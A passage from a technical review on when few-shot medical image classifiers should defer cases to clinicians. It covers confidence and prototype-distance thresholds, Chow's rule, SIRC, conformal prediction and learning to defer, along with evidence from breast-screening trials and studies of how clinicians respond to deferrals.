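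The drop may not be due to domain shift alone, since the skin datasets can differ in their diseases as well as their cameras. The classifier was also weak on its own dataset, where its average F1 score over seven classes was only 11.6%. This suggests that it gave the most common diagnosis to nearly every patient. Rahman and colleagues did not measure OOD detection or rejection.

*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) discusses programs that outline organs and lesions in scans and ask clinicians for help. It recommends testing them by varying the equipment and the clinical difficulty separately, so that a program gets no credit for requesting help with every unfamiliar texture.

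The dermatology clinic could do this by photographing the same lesions with its dermatoscope and a phone, choosing some that are easy to diagnose and some that are borderline. It would compute both scores with the same five-shot classifier and record which diagnoses were wrong. If prototype distance rose for every phone picture but no more for wrong diagnoses than for right ones, it would be detecting the change of device without helping to identify errors. Kuritcyn and colleagues' slides include the necessary pairs, so a researcher with access to them could run much of this test without collecting new images.

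## How does a score become a rule for sending a case to a clinician?

A clinic turns a score into a deferral rule by choosing a threshold, and the best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than a review. Softmax confidence is useful for setting it because it estimates the chance that a diagnosis is right, but the estimate holds only for patients who have one of the listed diseases. A second threshold, on prototype distance, can catch some of the patients who don't. A clinic with 25 labelled images can set either threshold only roughly, and the statistical guarantees available for small samples do not cover a new camera or an unlisted disease.

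### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong diagnosis costs as much as 20 reviews. If the classifier is right with probability *p*, an automatic diagnosis has an expected cost of 20(1 − *p*) reviews, while deferral costs one. The automatic diagnosis is cheaper when *p* is above 0.95. In general, the clinic should defer when

$$p<1-\frac{c_{\text{review}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on automatic character recognition.

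The simple version treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose instead that a missed melanoma counts as much as 100 clinician reviews and any other error counts as much as five. If a lesion has probabilities of 0.97 for mole, 0.02 for melanoma and 0.01 for keratosis, calling it a mole has an expected loss of 2.05 reviews. Deferring it takes only one review, so the clinic should defer it even though the confidence is above 0.95. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (Akhtar and Tanveer, 2026) extends the calculation to models that may answer with a list of possible diseases. It adds penalties for omitting the true disease, for the length of the list and for each deferral, and lets the hospital set their sizes.

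Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose a wrong diagnosis counts as much as 20 clinician reviews. If diagnoses with a confidence of 0.97 are right only 90% of the time, the expected loss from accepting each one is equivalent to two reviews, instead of the 0.6 implied by its confidence. Deferring a case takes only one review, so the clinic should have deferred them all.

The threshold of 0.95 is also correct only if the clinician is always right. If the clinician misdiagnoses a share *e* of the referred cases, the cost of each deferral rises by 20*e* on average, and the threshold falls to 0.95 − *e*. With an error rate of 10%, the classifier should keep every case that scores above 0.85.

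The third assumption is that the patient has one of the listed diseases. Softmax computes *p* on that basis. If there is a chance *r* that the patient has something else, the diagnosis is right with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. With *r* = 0.03, the confidence has to exceed 0.979 to justify an automatic diagnosis. Once *r* exceeds 0.05, no confidence is high enough. If the classifier calls a Merkel cell carcinoma a dermatofibroma with 99% confidence, Chow's rule accepts the diagnosis because the rule has no term for *r*.

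A large prototype distance suggests that *r* is high, but converting the distance into a probability would require examples of unlisted diseases and an estimate of how common they are. Few clinics have either, but they can set a separate limit on the distance instead.

### Two thresholds

The clinic can set two thresholds and defer a case if the classifier's confidence is too low or the case is too far from the prototypes. In the earlier example, one query was on a prototype, two were far from both prototypes and one was halfway between them. With a minimum confidence of 0.95 and a maximum squared distance of 10, the clinic would accept only the query on the prototype. It could also tell why each of the others was deferred by checking which threshold the query failed.

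Adding a second threshold can increase the number of deferrals. If each threshold alone accepts 95% of familiar cases and their rejections are independent, the two together accept 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If both reject the same cases, they still accept 95% together. To accept 95% overall with independent rejections, the clinic would have to loosen each threshold until it alone accepts about 97.5%.

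Among familiar cases, low confidence is a better sign of a wrong diagnosis than distance, so a clinic that rarely sees unlisted diseases should spend most of its review time on low-confidence cases. Distance is still useful, because the two filters in Anthony and Kamnitsas's trial removed different images.

A pair of thresholds also misses cases that narrowly pass both. In the example, a lesion with a confidence of 0.951 and a squared distance of 9.9 passes, although both scores are suspiciously close to their limits. A rule based on a combined score, such as PROTON's weighted sum, can defer it.

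### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed another, called SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), to leave the confidence ranking almost unchanged for familiar images and to penalise images with unusual features:

$$C=-(1-\text{confidence})\left(1+e^{-b(s-a)}\right)$$

A lower *C* means the image is more suspicious. The feature score *s* has to be higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so a clinic could use the negative of the prototype distance. Xia and Bouganis set *a* to the average *s* of familiar images minus three standard deviations, and *b* to 1 divided by the standard deviation.

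For an image with an average *s*, the second bracket is 1.05, so a confidence of 0.90 gives *C* = −0.105. For an image with *s* five standard deviations below average, the bracket is 8.4, so a confidence of 0.98 gives *C* = −0.168. SIRC therefore ranks the second image as more suspicious, whereas softmax confidence alone would rank it as less suspicious.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on networks they had trained fully on 200 classes of everyday photographs. One version combined softmax confidence with Residual, the score based on directions in which the training embeddings hardly vary. The table gives the percentage of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar images that the network classified correctly. This differs slightly from the usual FPR95, which sets the threshold using all familiar images.

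| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | SIRC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 56.8 | 11.0 |
| Textures | 36.6 | 19.8 |
| Colorectal tissue | 30.3 | 27.0 |
| Colonoscopy frames | 26.5 | 27.3 |
| Related classes of photograph | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Average of all nine sets | 43.3 | 35.0 |

More than four fifths of SIRC's average gain comes from noise and texture images. On images from related classes, which are the closest match to an unlisted skin disease, SIRC did no better than softmax confidence.

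SIRC's main advantage is that a bad feature score does little damage. On colonoscopy frames, Residual alone was worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 38%, yet SIRC's acceptance rate was less than one percentage point higher than that of softmax confidence. ViM, which adds Residual to energy, accepted 44.6% of the frames, compared with 14.2% for energy alone. This matters for a few-shot classifier because its distance estimates are imprecise. SIRC also separated right from wrong diagnoses almost as well as softmax confidence, with an AUROC less than 0.2 points lower, while energy's was about eight points lower.

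Xia and Bouganis found that plain softmax confidence was still the best choice when OOD images were rare or errors on them carried a small penalty, because errors on familiar images made up most of the total penalty. They counted only new classes as OOD, so their results do not cover a familiar class imaged in a new way, such as a melanoma photographed with a phone.

SIRC can miss an unfamiliar image when the classifier is very confident, because it multiplies the penalty by 1 − confidence. For example, an image with a confidence of 0.999999 and an *s* ten standard deviations below average gets *C* = −0.001. An ordinary image with a confidence of 0.95 gets −0.05, so it is treated as far more suspicious. A pair of thresholds avoids this problem because the separate limit on distance would flag the first image. SIRC therefore suits classifiers whose confidence drops at least a little on unfamiliar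 images.

### Placing a threshold with few images

Both a pair of thresholds and SIRC need a cut-off, which normally comes from labelled images kept out of training. If the clinic has 20 such images and wants to accept 95% of familiar cases, it accepts 19 and flags the most unusual one, so a single image determines the 95% cut-off.

The true share of familiar cases flagged depends heavily on which 20 images the clinic collects. If the clinic sets the limit at the second most unusual score, that share will lie between 1.8% and 21.6% in nine out of ten such samples. Among 950 patients with familiar diseases, that means 17 to 205 reviews. If the clinic instead holds out 200 images and sets the limit at the tenth most unusual score, the range narrows to about 3% to 8%.

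The clinic cannot avoid the problem by measuring distances on its support images, because each image helped form its own prototype. In the earlier 512-dimensional model, the average squared distance from a five-shot prototype is 614 for a new case but only 410 for a support image. A threshold that accepts 95% of support images would flag nearly every new case. Leaving each image out of the prototype when measuring its distance works better. The average squared distance from a melanoma image to the mean of the other four is then 640, slightly above 614 because the mean uses four images instead of five.

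Chow's threshold is even harder to check. It requires that diagnoses with a confidence of at least 0.95 are right at least 95% of the time. If a clinic tests 20 such diagnoses and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The clinic would need 59 correct diagnoses in a row to show with 95% certainty that the rate is below 5%.

### A test that works with 19 images

A conformal test deals with small samples by ranking a new image among held-out familiar ones. If *n* is the number of held-out images and *B* is any score that is higher for unfamiliar images, the program computes

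$$p_{\text{test}}(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of held-out images with }B\ge B(x)}{n+1}$$

A familiar image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it gets a value of 5% or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of scores and requires only that the held-out images and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to come in any order.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of held-out images. With 18 images that is 5.3%, so the test cannot flag any image at the 5% level, however unusual. With 19 it is exactly 5%, and the test flags an image that looks stranger than all 19. Akhtar and Tanveer defer only when the p-value is below 5%, so their rule needs at least 20 images. A separate test for each disease would need 19 held-out images per disease, or 95 for the clinic's five diseases.

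The 5% limit is an average over all the samples of 19 images that a clinic might draw. Once a clinic has drawn its sample, its true false alarm rate could easily be between 0.3% and 15%. The limit also applies only to familiar cases. A score that can't distinguish unfamiliar cases from familiar ones would still meet it, but would catch only one unfamiliar case in 20.

A clinic can also combine scores by ranking images on each one. Akhtar and Tanveer rank each image on four scores: its distance to reference images, its energy, its softmax confidence, and the disagreement between different wordings of the disease descriptions. One of their candidate rules takes the most suspicious of the four ranks and ranks it again among the held-out images. A clinic could do the same with two scores, prototype distance and softmax confidence. The second ranking keeps the false alarm rate near 5%, whereas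 two separate thresholds could raise it to 10%. Akhtar and Tanveer warn that their formal guarantee does not cover the combined rank, because they compute that rank from the same held-out images.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction is usually used to list the diseases that remain plausible for a patient, rather than to decide whether to send the case to a clinician. The method guarantees that the list contains the true disease for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. Papers call this share coverage, but we have already defined coverage as the share of cases that the classifier decides, so *inclusion rate* is a clearer name here.

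The program first scores how badly each held-out image's true label fits, for example as 1 minus the probability of the true disease. For a 90% inclusion rate and 19 held-out images, it takes the 18th smallest score as the cutoff, since 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every disease with a probability of at least 0.15. A lesion with 0.60 for melanoma, 0.30 for mole and 0.10 for all other diseases combined gets a set of two. A natural deferral rule is to accept a diagnosis only when the set contains exactly one disease and send all other cases to a clinician. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) also uses the set's size to measure uncertainty.

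The 90% guarantee applies to all patients together, so fewer than 90% of the automatic diagnoses may be right. If the classifier lists one disease for 50 of 100 patients and several for the other 50, all ten lists that omit the correct disease may fall in the first group, and one in five automatic diagnoses will be wrong.

The guarantee also does not hold for each disease separately. In one of Akhtar and Tanveer's tests, an earlier conformal method included the true diagnosis for 96.4% of skin patients overall but for only 77.0% of those with actinic keratosis, a rough patch caused by sun damage. Their own method, CALCoDe, finds diseases with low inclusion rates on validation images and loosens the threshold for them. When a disease has too few images to compute such a threshold, CALCoDe includes it in every patient's set of possible diagnoses. At the 95% level this happens with fewer than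 19 images, so a clinic with five images per disease that wanted this protection for every disease would get all five diseases for every patient.

Finally, no prediction set can contain a disease that is not on the classifier's list. An image of an unlisted disease may even produce a set with only one diagnosis, which looks reassuring, because an image far from every listed class can still get a high softmax confidence.

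### Conformal methods for few-shot classifiers

A few-shot classifier needs labelled images to learn from, and a conformal method needs them to set its threshold. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025), in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, studied what happens when the same images serve both purposes. The classifier fits the images it has learned from better than it fits new ones, so the threshold is too strict and the prediction sets leave out the true disease too often. Support images lie too close to their own prototypes for the same reason.

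The method treats the new image like a support image. It first adds the image to the support set with the label melanoma, recomputes the prototypes, and checks whether the image fits that label about as well as the other images fit theirs. It then repeats this for every other disease and keeps the labels that pass. The comparison is fair because, under the correct label, the new image influences the prototypes in the same way as any support image.

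In the example from the first section, the five melanoma images had an average of (2, 2). Adding a new image at (6, 2) moves the average to (2.67, 2). The new image is at a squared distance of 11.1 from this average, while the original five are at 2.8 or less. If the new image is also farther from the average than each of the 20 images of other diseases is from its own prototype, it ranks last of 26. Its value is then 1/26, or 3.8%, which rules out melanoma at the 5% level. For an image far from all five prototypes, every label could be ruled out, leaving an empty set, which Akhtar and Tanveer treat as a deferral. Prototype distance would let one procedure flag both ambiguous and remote cases. However, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues used scores based on class probabilities, so their experiments did not test this variant.

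Refitting the classifier for every patient and every label with gradient-based training took at least 2.8 seconds per image on a task with 16 classes. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues instead compute prototypes directly from the text and support embeddings, which took 30 milliseconds.

Two other methods adapt the classifier without using the labels. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, adjust it on the held-out labelled images and the new images together, aiming for decisive predictions that match the known disease frequencies. Bozorgtabar, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *LATA*, smooth the probabilities across similar images and use a separate error-predicting module to raise or lower the scores. Both methods treat labelled and new images alike, so their scores can still be ranked fairly against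 each other.

Bozorgtabar and colleagues compared all these methods on nine tasks using tissue, eye and chest images, with 16 labelled images per class and a target inclusion rate of 90%.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Inclusion rate (%) | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text descriptions, images only for the threshold | 50.2 | 89.0 | 3.99 |
| Same images for learning and threshold | 67.1 | 84.2 | 2.40 |
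| Full conformal adaptation | 67.1 | 89.6 | 2.91 |
| Adaptation without labels (2025) | 55.2 | 89.8 | 3.30 |
| LATA | 57.0 | 90.0 | 3.07 |

Reusing the images gave the smallest sets but left out the true disease for about six more patients in every 100 than the target allowed. Full conformal adaptation kept the accuracy and came close to the target. It also looks most practical for a small clinic, because it can handle one patient at a time and needs no images beyond the support set.

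Sets of about three diseases are still too large for much automation. How many cases a clinic could decide automatically depends on the disease. When LATA graded prostate tissue, it gave a single answer for 63% of non-cancerous images and 80% of images with the highest grade. It gave two answers for most images of the two middle grades, which pathologists also often disagree about.

Even when the device stayed the same, the inclusion rate often missed its target on individual datasets. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues point out that test images come from new patients and that a support set with equal numbers of images for each disease does not match the mix of diseases in a clinic, either of which breaks exchangeability.

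### Why a new camera voids the guarantee

Domain shift breaks exchangeability more severely. If the classifier gives the true disease lower probabilities on phone pictures, a threshold set on dermatoscope images will exclude the true disease too often. The size of this error can't be calculated from the dermatoscope images alone.

Akhtar and Tanveer set thresholds on dermatoscope images and tested them on ordinary clinical photographs of five skin conditions, aiming for an inclusion rate of 95%. With the vision-language model PubMedCLIP, a standard conformal method reached 72.2% overall and 31.4% for the worst-affected disease. With OpenAI's general model, CLIP, the same method reached 98.4%, but only by listing an average of 4.88 of the five conditions. CALCoDe reached 99.9% across four models but listed 4.99 conditions on average, which gives a doctor almost no information.

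CALCoDe's separate test for unfamiliar images was just as unpredictable. At the 5% level, it deferred 83.2% of the phone photographs with BiomedCLIP and 0.9% with CLIP. The photographs were the same for both models, so the deferral rate depended on how each model arranges its embeddings. A clinic therefore cannot infer from a 5% setting how many phone photographs it will have to review, and has to try the rule on a sample of them. CALCoDe also divides its labelled images into four groups with separate purposes, which makes it unsuitable when only 25 labelled images are available.

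### The workload among 1,000 patients

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have unlisted diseases, and its detector has an FPR95 of 78%, as GLAli did on 40 skin diseases. The detector flags 11 of those 50 patients and misses the other 39. It also flags about 48 of the remaining 950 patients, so the clinician receives about 59 referrals, and fewer than one in five are for an unlisted disease.

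The classifier then diagnoses 941 patients, 4.1% of whom have an unlisted disease. The corrected version of Chow's rule raises the confidence threshold for all 941 from 0.95 to 0.991.

The costs do not require a clinic to accept 95% of familiar cases. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, GLAli's AUROC of 71% determines the share of each group that any threshold would flag. Under this assumption, the detector would catch about 20% of unfamiliar cases at the 95% threshold, close to the measured 22%. The table's second row gives the measured result, and the next two rows give predictions based on the same assumption. The cost is one for each review plus 20 for each missed unfamiliar case, and it excludes wrong diagnoses of listed diseases.

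| Rule | Familiar cases flagged | Unfamiliar cases flagged | Unfamiliar cases missed | Cost in reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Accept 95% of familiar cases | 48 | 11 | 39 | 839 |
| Accept 65% of familiar cases | 330 | 33 | 17 | 703 |
| Catch 90% of unfamiliar cases | 655 | 45 | 5 | 800 |
| Defer everybody | 950 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |

The cheapest rule would flag about a third of familiar patients, far more than the usual 5%. It would still cost only 30% less than reviewing everybody, because the detector is weak. A clinic that can review only 60 patients would need a threshold close to the 95% one and would have to accept the 39 misses. If only five patients in 1,000 had unlisted diseases, the same threshold would catch one of the five and flag about 50 familiar patients.

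### Learning to defer

All of these rules use only the classifier's uncertainty to assess a case, and so do most tests of them. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) reviews 22 studies, many of which set aside the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. In a study of diabetic eye disease, setting aside a fifth of the images raised accuracy notably. But accuracy on the remaining images can rise even if the clinician misdiagnoses every image set aside, and Kurz and colleagues leave work with human experts to future research.

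Learning to defer includes the clinician's errors in the rule. It replaces the fixed error rate *e* from Chow's rule with one that depends on the image, and defers when

$$P(\text{clinician right}\mid x)-\frac{c_{\text{review}}}{c_{\text{error}}}>P(\text{classifier right}\mid x)$$

A classifier might have a 0.90 probability of being right about each of two lesions. If the dermatologist is right about 97% of lesions like the first, deferral is worth 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92 after subtracting the penalty for deferring, so the clinic should defer. If the dermatologist is right about only 80% of lesions like the second, deferral is worth 0.75, so the clinic should use the classifier's diagnosis. A rule based on softmax confidence alone would treat both lesions the same way because it doesn't account for the dermatologist's accuracy.

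One common design gives the network an extra output for "defer" and trains it on images for which the developer has both the true disease *y* and the clinician's answer *m*:

$$L=-\log p_y(x)-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

The second term counts only when the clinician was right. Training therefore raises the "defer" output for images that the clinician tends to get right, but this output shares a fixed total probability with the disease outputs, so raising one leaves less for the others. A fully trained network defers when the clinician is more likely than the classifier to be right. This version includes no penalty for requesting a review, but a developer can make the network defer less often by giving the second term less weight.

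The true diagnosis has to come from a source other than the clinician, such as a biopsy, because otherwise the clinician is right by definition. The training set also has to contain enough of the clinician's mistakes. A dermatologist who reads the clinic's 25 support images and gets 23 right makes only two mistakes, too few to show which kinds of lesions the dermatologist tends to misdiagnose.

Methods that need fewer clinician labels make stronger assumptions. The simplest estimates one accuracy per disease and ignores differences between images. Even that estimate is imprecise with few labels, since a dermatologist who gets five out of five melanomas right could have a true accuracy as low as 55%. Another method trains a small model on the images the clinician has read, using embeddings from a pretrained network, to predict the clinician's answers for the rest. These predictions serve as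 extra training labels, so any mistakes in them carry over to the deferral rule. A third trains on the answers of many clinicians and represents a new clinician using a few of their answers, much as a few-shot classifier learns a new disease from a few images. This works only if the new clinician makes mistakes similar to those of the others.

A disease that is not among the classifier's listed diagnoses remains a problem for all of these methods. The "defer" output comes from the same network as the diagnosis and was trained only on familiar images, so the network may give a Merkel cell carcinoma a low value for "defer" and a high one for dermatofibroma. A clinic that uses learning to defer would still need a limit on prototype distance, which it can apply before the learned rule.

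## Does sending flagged cases to clinicians improve diagnosis?

Sending flagged cases to clinicians probably improves diagnosis in breast cancer screening. In three large prospective studies, radiologists found more cancers when a program sorted the mammograms (breast X-rays), and in two of them they also did much less reading. These studies show what deferral can achieve, but such programs learn from very large collections of images and mostly use confidence to decide which cases to defer, so the results don't establish how much a 5-shot classifier's flags would help. Experiments also suggest that clinicians decide differently when they know a program has deferred, and that people often struggle with the same cases as the program.

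### Replaying old readings

The first evidence came from simulations in which researchers ran a program on old images with known outcomes and used the original clinician's recorded opinion wherever the program deferred.

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that scores each mammogram from 0 to 1 for signs of cancer. The program labels exams with very low scores normal and those with very high scores suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. Because there are only two classes, a score near the middle means low softmax confidence.

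Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) introduced CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. This small add-on needs only the confidence score of an existing program. It uses past cases to estimate how often the program and the clinicians were right at each score, and defers to the clinicians at scores where they did better. Few cancers fall at any one score, so it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores.

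The table gives results, in per cent, on test images from Germany (Leibig and colleagues) and the UK (CoDoC). Sensitivity is the share of cancers caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are correctly cleared.

| Test | Measure | Clinicians alone | Program alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, one radiologist | Sensitivity | 87.2 | 84.6 | 89.8 |
| Germany, one radiologist | Specificity | 93.4 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
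| UK, double reading | Sensitivity | 67.6 | 64.9 | 68.3 |
| UK, double reading | Specificity | 96.1 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

In both countries the program alone did worse than the clinicians, but the two combined did better than either alone. This was possible because the program was more accurate than a radiologist on the cases it was confident about. Sensitivities were much lower in the UK because that test included every cancer found within 39 months, even those the readers had missed, whereas the German test included only cancers that screening had found.

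The version of the CoDoC paper published in 2023 reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with 66% less work for clinicians. The specificities in the table imply a reduction in false positives nearer 20%. Another setting in the preprint raised sensitivity to 71.0% but lowered specificity to 95.1%. If about 16 in 1,000 women had cancer, as in this test, that setting would find roughly one more cancer and recall about 20 more healthy women for every 2,000 screened.

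On chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial programs. For the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have significantly improved results. Deferral needs a score that separates the cases where clinicians do better from those where the program does better, and some programs do not provide one.

Researchers have since applied the same approach to other organs. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a 2025 study of liver scarring, describes a rule that divides scans between a program and a radiologist. On the test sets, the rule reduced the number of assessments the radiologist had to make by 74% to 92%. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the program was better at diagnosing early scarring.

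All these results depend on the assumption that a clinician would have given the same answer to a deferred case as in the original reading. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident prediction, right or wrong. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, described its tests as explorations of "hypothetical medical settings".

### Prospective studies in breast screening

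Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested Leibig and colleagues' approach at 12 German screening sites. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The program tagged some exams as normal, but radiologists still read every exam. It also raised an alert when a radiologist cleared an exam that the program had classified as highly suspicious.

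In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with the program and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each exam whether to use the program, and they used it more often for exams tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this. Their analysis of a placebo comparison, where no effect should appear, gave a difference of 0.8%, but with a margin of about 10 points either way.

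PRAIM also showed how far real radiologists depart from the simulation. They accepted only 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and those led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers in that group. Radiologists also sent 8,032 exams tagged normal to a consensus meeting, and 20 of the women turned out to have cancer, which a fully automatic version would have missed. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that the automatic version would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary reading, but this estimate also comes from a simulation.

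The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden. An AI program estimated the risk of each exam to decide whether one or two radiologists would read it, and also helped them spot suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with double reading of every exam. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 18%. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the program and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

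According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the program also reduced radiologists' reading in MASAI by 44%. However, a radiologist read every exam, so the trial tested a way of assigning a second reader rather than automatic diagnosis. The trial also cannot separate the effect of sorting exams from that of pointing out suspicious areas.

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested a partly automatic strategy in a Spanish trial with 31,301 women. A program classified low-risk exams as normal without any radiologist, and two radiologists read the others with its help. For comparison, two other radiologists read every exam in the usual way. The partly automatic strategy reduced reading by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000. It also recalled 14.8% more women, which exceeded the limit set for the trial. Both increases came from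 ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which produces a three-dimensional image, detection and recall stayed about the same.

This trial comes closest to the clinic's deferral rule, but the only decision its program made alone was to call an exam normal. A skin classifier would also have to name diseases, and some patients would have diseases that are not on its list. The clinic also could not match the training data. Leibig and colleagues drew on a collection of about 1.2 million exams, and even CoDoC's small add-on was trained on 12,169 past cases with clinicians' opinions, including 243 cancers.

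Thresholds can also fail when a program moves to a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* includes a trial run of Google's mammography program at 12 British sites, where its output did not affect patients' care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the program needed a new threshold, even though it had been trained on far more data than the clinic's 25 images.

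### How clinicians respond to a deferral

Clinicians who know that a program has withheld its answer may decide differently from those working without a program. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 hospital clinicians in the United States. Each read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three.

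Every clinician first handled three cases without a program. In the next six, half the clinicians saw all of the program's predictions. For the other half, the message "the model defers to you" replaced some of the predictions. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses, instead of a confidence score, to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, which made up about 11% of those withheld. The table gives the results for these predictions, in per cent.

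| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 62 | 31 | 40 |
| The mostly wrong predictions | 50 | 41 | 55 |
| The deferral message | 55 | 42 | 41 |

Deferring instead of showing wrong predictions prevented the unneeded treatments those predictions had caused, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments. Overall accuracy after a deferral was 7 points lower than without a program, although this difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians always saw the cases without a program first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

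Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though everyone had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Clinicians may also have focused on the diseases whose predictions they could still see. The second explanation would not apply to a skin classifier that withholds its whole answer, but a doctor could still read a deferral as a sign that the lesion is harmless.

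Experience with decision-support programs may reduce the problem. The share of missed treatments was higher after a deferral than without a program, by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a program at work and by 2 points among those who had. The two groups also differed in age, sex and training, and Jabbour and colleagues did not test this comparison for statistical significance.

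In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) varied what people were told when a program deferred to them. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. The program had deferred on all 80 photographs, and its prediction was right for half of them. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the program had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think this message may have made people concentrate harder.

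Showing the program's guess lowered accuracy on average. It helped a little when the guess was right, but when the guess was wrong and people saw it without a deferral message, their accuracy was 41.9%, compared with about 51% in the other conditions. This suggests that a clinic should hide the classifier's guess on a flagged case, at least until the clinician has recorded an opinion. The alerts in PRAIM likewise appeared only after the radiologist had judged the exam.

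No one in either experiment was told why the program had deferred. A clinic with separate thresholds for softmax confidence and prototype distance could tell doctors whether a lesion resembles two known diseases or none. Knowing that it resembles none might discourage a doctor from reading the deferral as good news, but this is untested.

None of these studies varied the number of false alarms, so it is unclear at what point clinicians become less attentive. In PRAIM, about one in eleven alerts that radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, yet radiologists still spent a median of 99 seconds on exams with an alert, compared with 16 seconds on exams tagged as normal and 30 seconds on exams with neither. The exams tagged as normal may have been easier, or the tag may have made radiologists less careful.

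### Do clinicians get the deferred cases right?

A clinician's average accuracy can be a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, people were right about 66% of the photographs that the program classified correctly but only 51% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. Volunteers had labelled about 96% of the project's photographs correctly overall. The volunteers were not the people in the experiment, and the test photographs were selected to be difficult, but a simulation that assumed 96% accuracy on every deferred photograph would still greatly overstate the benefit of deferral.

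Rare diseases can also be hard for clinicians. *Deep-learning tool for early identification of non-traumatic intracranial hemorrhage etiology* reports a test in which doctors looked for the cause of a brain haemorrhage on CT scans. Without help, they recognised 87% of burst aneurysms but only 26% of cases of moyamoya disease, a rare narrowing of the brain's arteries. When they saw the deep-learning program's probabilities, their overall accuracy rose from 72.5% to 80.3%, but their sensitivity for moyamoya disease did not improve.

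None of these studies compares specialists with generalists on cases that a medical classifier deferred. The nearest evidence comes from *AI-augmented differential diagnosis of granulomatous rosacea and lupus miliaris disseminatus faciei*, which covers two easily confused facial skin diseases. On 30 patients, three dermatologists averaged 68.9% accuracy, five dermatology trainees 64.7% and two general practitioners 58.3%. With so few doctors, the differences are uncertain.

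Such a gap could decide whether deferral helps. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the detector referred 59 people, 11 with unlisted diseases and 48 with familiar ones. Suppose the classifier would have diagnosed 38 of the 48 correctly and none of the 11, since it cannot name a disease that is not on its list. A dermatologist with 68.9% accuracy would diagnose about 41 of the 59 correctly, slightly more than the classifier's 38. A general practitioner with 58.3% accuracy would diagnose about 34 correctly. Referral to the general practitioner would produce fewer correct diagnoses than the classifier alone, although it might still be worthwhile if the unlisted diseases were dangerous cancers.

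The accuracies in this example come from an unusually difficult pair of diseases, so doctors would probably do better on ordinary moles. They can also examine the patient, take a biopsy or ask a colleague, which an experiment with images or written cases does not allow. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two or three senior readers with at least five years' experience reviewed mammograms that a program had flagged after human readers cleared them. A dermatology clinic could likewise send cases with a large prototype distance straight to a specialist.

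### What the rules require

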